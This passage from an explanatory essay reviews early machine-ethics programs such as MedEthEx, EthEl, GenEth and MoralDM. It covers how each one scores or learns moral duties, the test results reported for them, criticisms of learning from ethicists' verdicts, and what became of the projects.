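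Unlike the Andersons, Pontier and Hoorn used duties to approximate utilitarianism rather than replace it. Calculating every consequence for everyone would take too long, so they treated the weighted sum as an estimate of an action's effect on total utility. They defended the intuition against killing one person to save five on similar grounds, arguing that people without it would probably find other killings more acceptable and so produce less utility overall. The extra rule adds 2 to the ordinary score for respecting a fully autonomous choice, while saving the patient's life adds at most 1.26 to the total. This doesn't fit well with treating the sum as an estimate of utility, because the only support for the 2 is that it gives the ethicists' answer. They also noticed that a fully autonomous request for euthanasia would get the same scores as the religious refusal, though active euthanasia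 is illegal in many countries.

### Who scores the duties?

MedEthEx infers the trade-offs between duties from experts' verdicts. Its clauses compare each duty separately against a minimum, so only the order of the levels matters, whereas Jeremy depended on their exact values. If the designers had scored severe harm at 20 instead of 2, the program would have learned different minimums and given the same eighteen verdicts.

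Someone still has to choose a level for each duty, and, as with Jeremy, changing one level can reverse the advice. The patient with the virus loses "somewhat" improved quality of life by refusing the drug. If his doctor considered the easing of his symptoms a significant improvement, the differences in favour of trying again would become 0, 4 and −2, and MedEthEx's advice would be to try again.

The cancer case shows how much the scoring depends on moral judgment. Anderson and colleagues count the patient's earlier death as some harm and the loss of a somewhat longer life as some lost benefit, though both describe the same few months. If a doctor counted those months only as a lost benefit at the same level, the differences would be 0, 2 and −2, as in the virus case, and MedEthEx would recommend accepting the refusal. In a utilitarian sum, the months would be a loss of the same size under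 either description.

MedEthEx users answer questions about the case, and the program converts their answers into levels using knowledge that the team took from ethicists. But it doesn't accept numerical probabilities. Its definitions describe actions that will "likely" cause harm, so a doctor must decide for herself how to score a one-in-five risk of death, a calculation that Jeremy at least attempted.

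EthEl, which reminds patients to take medication, automated a little more of the scoring because its duties change by the hour. A doctor enters when the medicine is due, the greatest harm that missing it could do and how long that harm would take to develop, and the greatest good the medicine could do and how long before the patient would lose that good. The Andersons programmed a learned principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics, and wrote in Scientific American that they believed it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions.

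As time passes, the robot uses these figures to recalculate how far each duty is satisfied or violated. It issues a reminder when the principle favours reminding over waiting, and emails the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. If the doctor enters severe harm (level 2) after eight hours and the harm builds up evenly, it reaches level 1 after four hours. If she had entered four hours, it would reach level 1 after two. The learned principle is the same in both cases, so the timing of the reminder depends on the doctor's estimate.

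### GenEth and the growth of a scale

MedEthEx's designers chose its duties and range of scores in advance. Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe GenEth as a general analyser of ethical dilemmas. It works out the duties and range of scores in a dialogue with an ethicist, who describes a case by its morally relevant features and states which action is better. The program infers a duty to maximise a feature present in the better action and a duty to minimise one present in the worse action.

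When two cases have identical descriptions but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist can resolve it by correcting a verdict, naming a feature that only one case has, or distinguishing finer degrees of a feature they share, which widens the scale. In an example about when a car should take control from its driver, the first three cases needed only scores from −1 to 1. A fourth had a bale of hay ahead and another vehicle close behind, and to describe it the Andersons used scores from −2 to 2 for collisions and for harm to people.

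They tested GenEth's principles in four areas: medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and driving. In their "ethical Turing test", five ethicists answered 28 questions each, and 123 of the 140 answers, or 88 percent, matched the program's. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person's answers, the agreement was 95 of 112, or 85 percent. About 60 percent of the questions were also training cases, which the program had learned to answer correctly. Still, on every question, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program's answer.

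The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about refusals of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx addresses. The Andersons say machines are less likely to work in such a sensitive area, but they had started with medicine because they expected the most agreement there.

The driving principle can also contradict itself, which the six cases did not reveal. Among other things, it prefers any action that does clearly better at staying in lane, and any action that does clearly better at preventing collisions. Suppose a driver steers out of her lane to avoid an object, and the car could return to the lane only by hitting it. Taking control is better for staying in lane and leaving her alone is better for preventing a collision, so the principle ranks each action above the other. It therefore fails consistency, the first of the Andersons' four tests. GenEth would prompt an ethicist who entered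 this case to correct the principle, but someone has to think of the case first. The Andersons acknowledge that a principle drawn from so few examples doesn't cover every interaction, and they expect further cases to refine it.

### Learning from stories

The extension of MoralDM, described in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (Blass and Forbus, 2015), moved further from arithmetic by making decisions through analogy alone. The original program compared each new story with every solved case in memory, which would be far too slow for a memory the size of a person's. The extension first uses a quick, rough comparison to pick out up to three similar cases, then compares those in detail with the Structure-Mapping Engine.

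They also added a program called SAGE, which merges similar cases into a generalisation. It records how often each fact holds among the merged cases and gives rare facts less influence. After it merges a story about a bomb with one about a trolley, the bomb and the trolley matter less than what the stories have in common.

Blass and Forbus used eight dilemmas from Waldmann and Dieterich. They left out MoralDM's other dilemmas because the right answer to those was always to do nothing, so a program could do well without understanding them. The eight form four pairs of near-identical stories with opposite answers. In one pair, the first story involves throwing a bomb onto a patio and the second involves throwing a guest onto the bomb. Most people accept harm as a side effect of saving more lives but reject it as the means of saving them, a distinction philosophers call the principle of double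 effect. The researchers tested the program on each dilemma with every possible selection of the other seven as its memory.

They tested searching that memory for generalisations only, individual cases only, and both together, against a baseline that compared the new story with every stored case. Searching only generalisations was exactly as accurate as the baseline. With all seven cases in memory, these two methods and the combined search answered every dilemma correctly. Searching only individual cases was almost perfect with four in memory but fell to 75 percent with seven, because the larger memory held more misleading near-matches. The original MoralDM had never done better than 75 percent on these dilemmas.

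None of the new methods could give a wrong answer. The program rejects any match that implies something known to be false about the new story, so it finds either the right answer or none. The researchers' rules made this easier by first working out whether the harm in each story was a means or a side effect. Each solved case in memory came with its answer and a reason that included this kind of fact. The program still had to find a matching case, but the hard moral analysis came from the rules. Blass and Forbus call the results preliminary and note that the set of dilemmas was narrow.

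The number of lives barely affected the decision. In their supplementary notes, Blass and Forbus translate the stored reason for throwing the bomb into plain English. According to that translation, neither throwing it nor doing nothing affects significantly more people than the alternative, although one choice kills one person and the other kills nine.

Blass and Forbus have a different view from the Andersons, who would have asked ethicists, of whose judgments a machine should learn. If a child runs in front of a driverless car at a narrow bridge, the car might have to hit the child or go over a cliff. Blass and Forbus think that two decent people could reasonably want opposite things, and that each one's car should do what its passenger would have done, with an exception for criminals and psychopaths.

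### Are verdicts good evidence?

A program that learns from verdicts can be no better than the people who supplied them. Hooker and Kim's general distrust of intuition applies to all these programs, but they direct their argument at the Andersons' method. In one of their examples, a patient doesn't want to take a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable, and the system must decide whether to notify his doctor. Notifying scores 0, 1 and −2 on the three duties, and not notifying scores 0, −1 and 2. The Andersons follow Buchanan and Brock in taking not notifying to be correct, and the program finds a principle that fits. Hooker and Kim object that an intuition is not an argument. A principle that reproduces the verdict can organise an ethicist's opinions, but it can't show that they are right.

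They also reject scoring autonomy. On their account, one person violates another's autonomy by interfering with a plan of action, and plans have conditions. If someone decides to cross the road when no cars are coming, pulling her back from a car she hasn't seen does not interfere with her plan. Similarly, the patient who refuses medicine because of false rumours presumably plans to refuse it if it is unsafe. Telling him that it is safe would not interfere with that plan, yet MedEthEx gives any further attempt to persuade him −1 on autonomy.

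The Andersons' reply is to limit machines to questions on which ethicists agree. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) think people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. That is plausible for a robot that looks after one patient's medicine, but less plausible for a robot that must divide its time, or a television remote, between two residents, because people disagree about what is fair even when a machine does the dividing.

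In their own test, all five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 of the 28 questions. On the other 11, at least one expert would have chosen differently, although most of the questions were cases the program had been trained on. A rule that machines may act only where experts are unanimous would exclude those 11, more than a third of the total. A majority rule would allow all 28, but that standard is closer to MoralDM's, with ethicists in place of ordinary participants.

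A bigger difficulty is that Hooker and Kim want machine ethics to help with dilemmas that experts can't resolve. A program that learns only from agreed cases can extend the agreement to new cases of the same kind, as MedEthEx did with its fourteen, but it has no data on disputed ones. The Andersons claim only that GenEth can show where a dispute lies. That could still be useful to a hospital ethics committee, even one that ignored the program's recommendation.

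### What came of this work

MedEthEx never got beyond an early prototype. The Andersons released GenEth as free software for Apple computers and used it to develop a principle for an eldercare robot. In a 2021 interview with her and colleagues, Susan Leigh Anderson still thought the approach suited machines working in particular areas, where only a few features matter. She said such a machine does not need to recognise which situations are ethical, because there are always better and worse actions, so the learned principle should govern everything it does, however trivial. That would mean scoring everything it does, and the 2015 paper does require a value for every duty on each "ethically significant" action.

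The closest successor to MedEthEx is METHAD, from the Technical University of Munich. *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, describes an algorithm that advises on a range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions, whereas MedEthEx handled one. According to IEAI's *METHAD*, the university's project page, the now-finished project aimed to build a prototype to support physicians, and the researchers tested several learning methods on it. One was inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from examples of good decisions and works out what rewards would make those decisions the best ones. This reverses Cloos's procedure for Utilibot, in which designers set the rewards and the planner derived the decisions. The program still uses numbers, but it infers them from the examples, so people no longer have to invent them.

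Forbus's group continued to work with analogy. It released the Structure-Mapping Engine's source code and a collection of 5,000 examples to encourage other researchers, according to Neuroscience News' *Making Computers Reason and Learn by Analogy*. The article repeats the claim that such a system needs only a handful of stories to decide as people do in psychology experiments. This is true of the eight dilemmas above, but it is little evidence about dilemmas of other kinds.

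None of these programs seems to have entered routine use by 2026. Most AI development has gone into deep learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from very large amounts of data. In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson objected that nobody vets the data and the resulting system is a black box, so he could not see how anyone would guarantee its ethical behaviour. GenEth's driving principle is easier to check, because anyone who reads its five clauses can find the conflict between staying in lane and avoiding a collision, and can add the case that would correct it.
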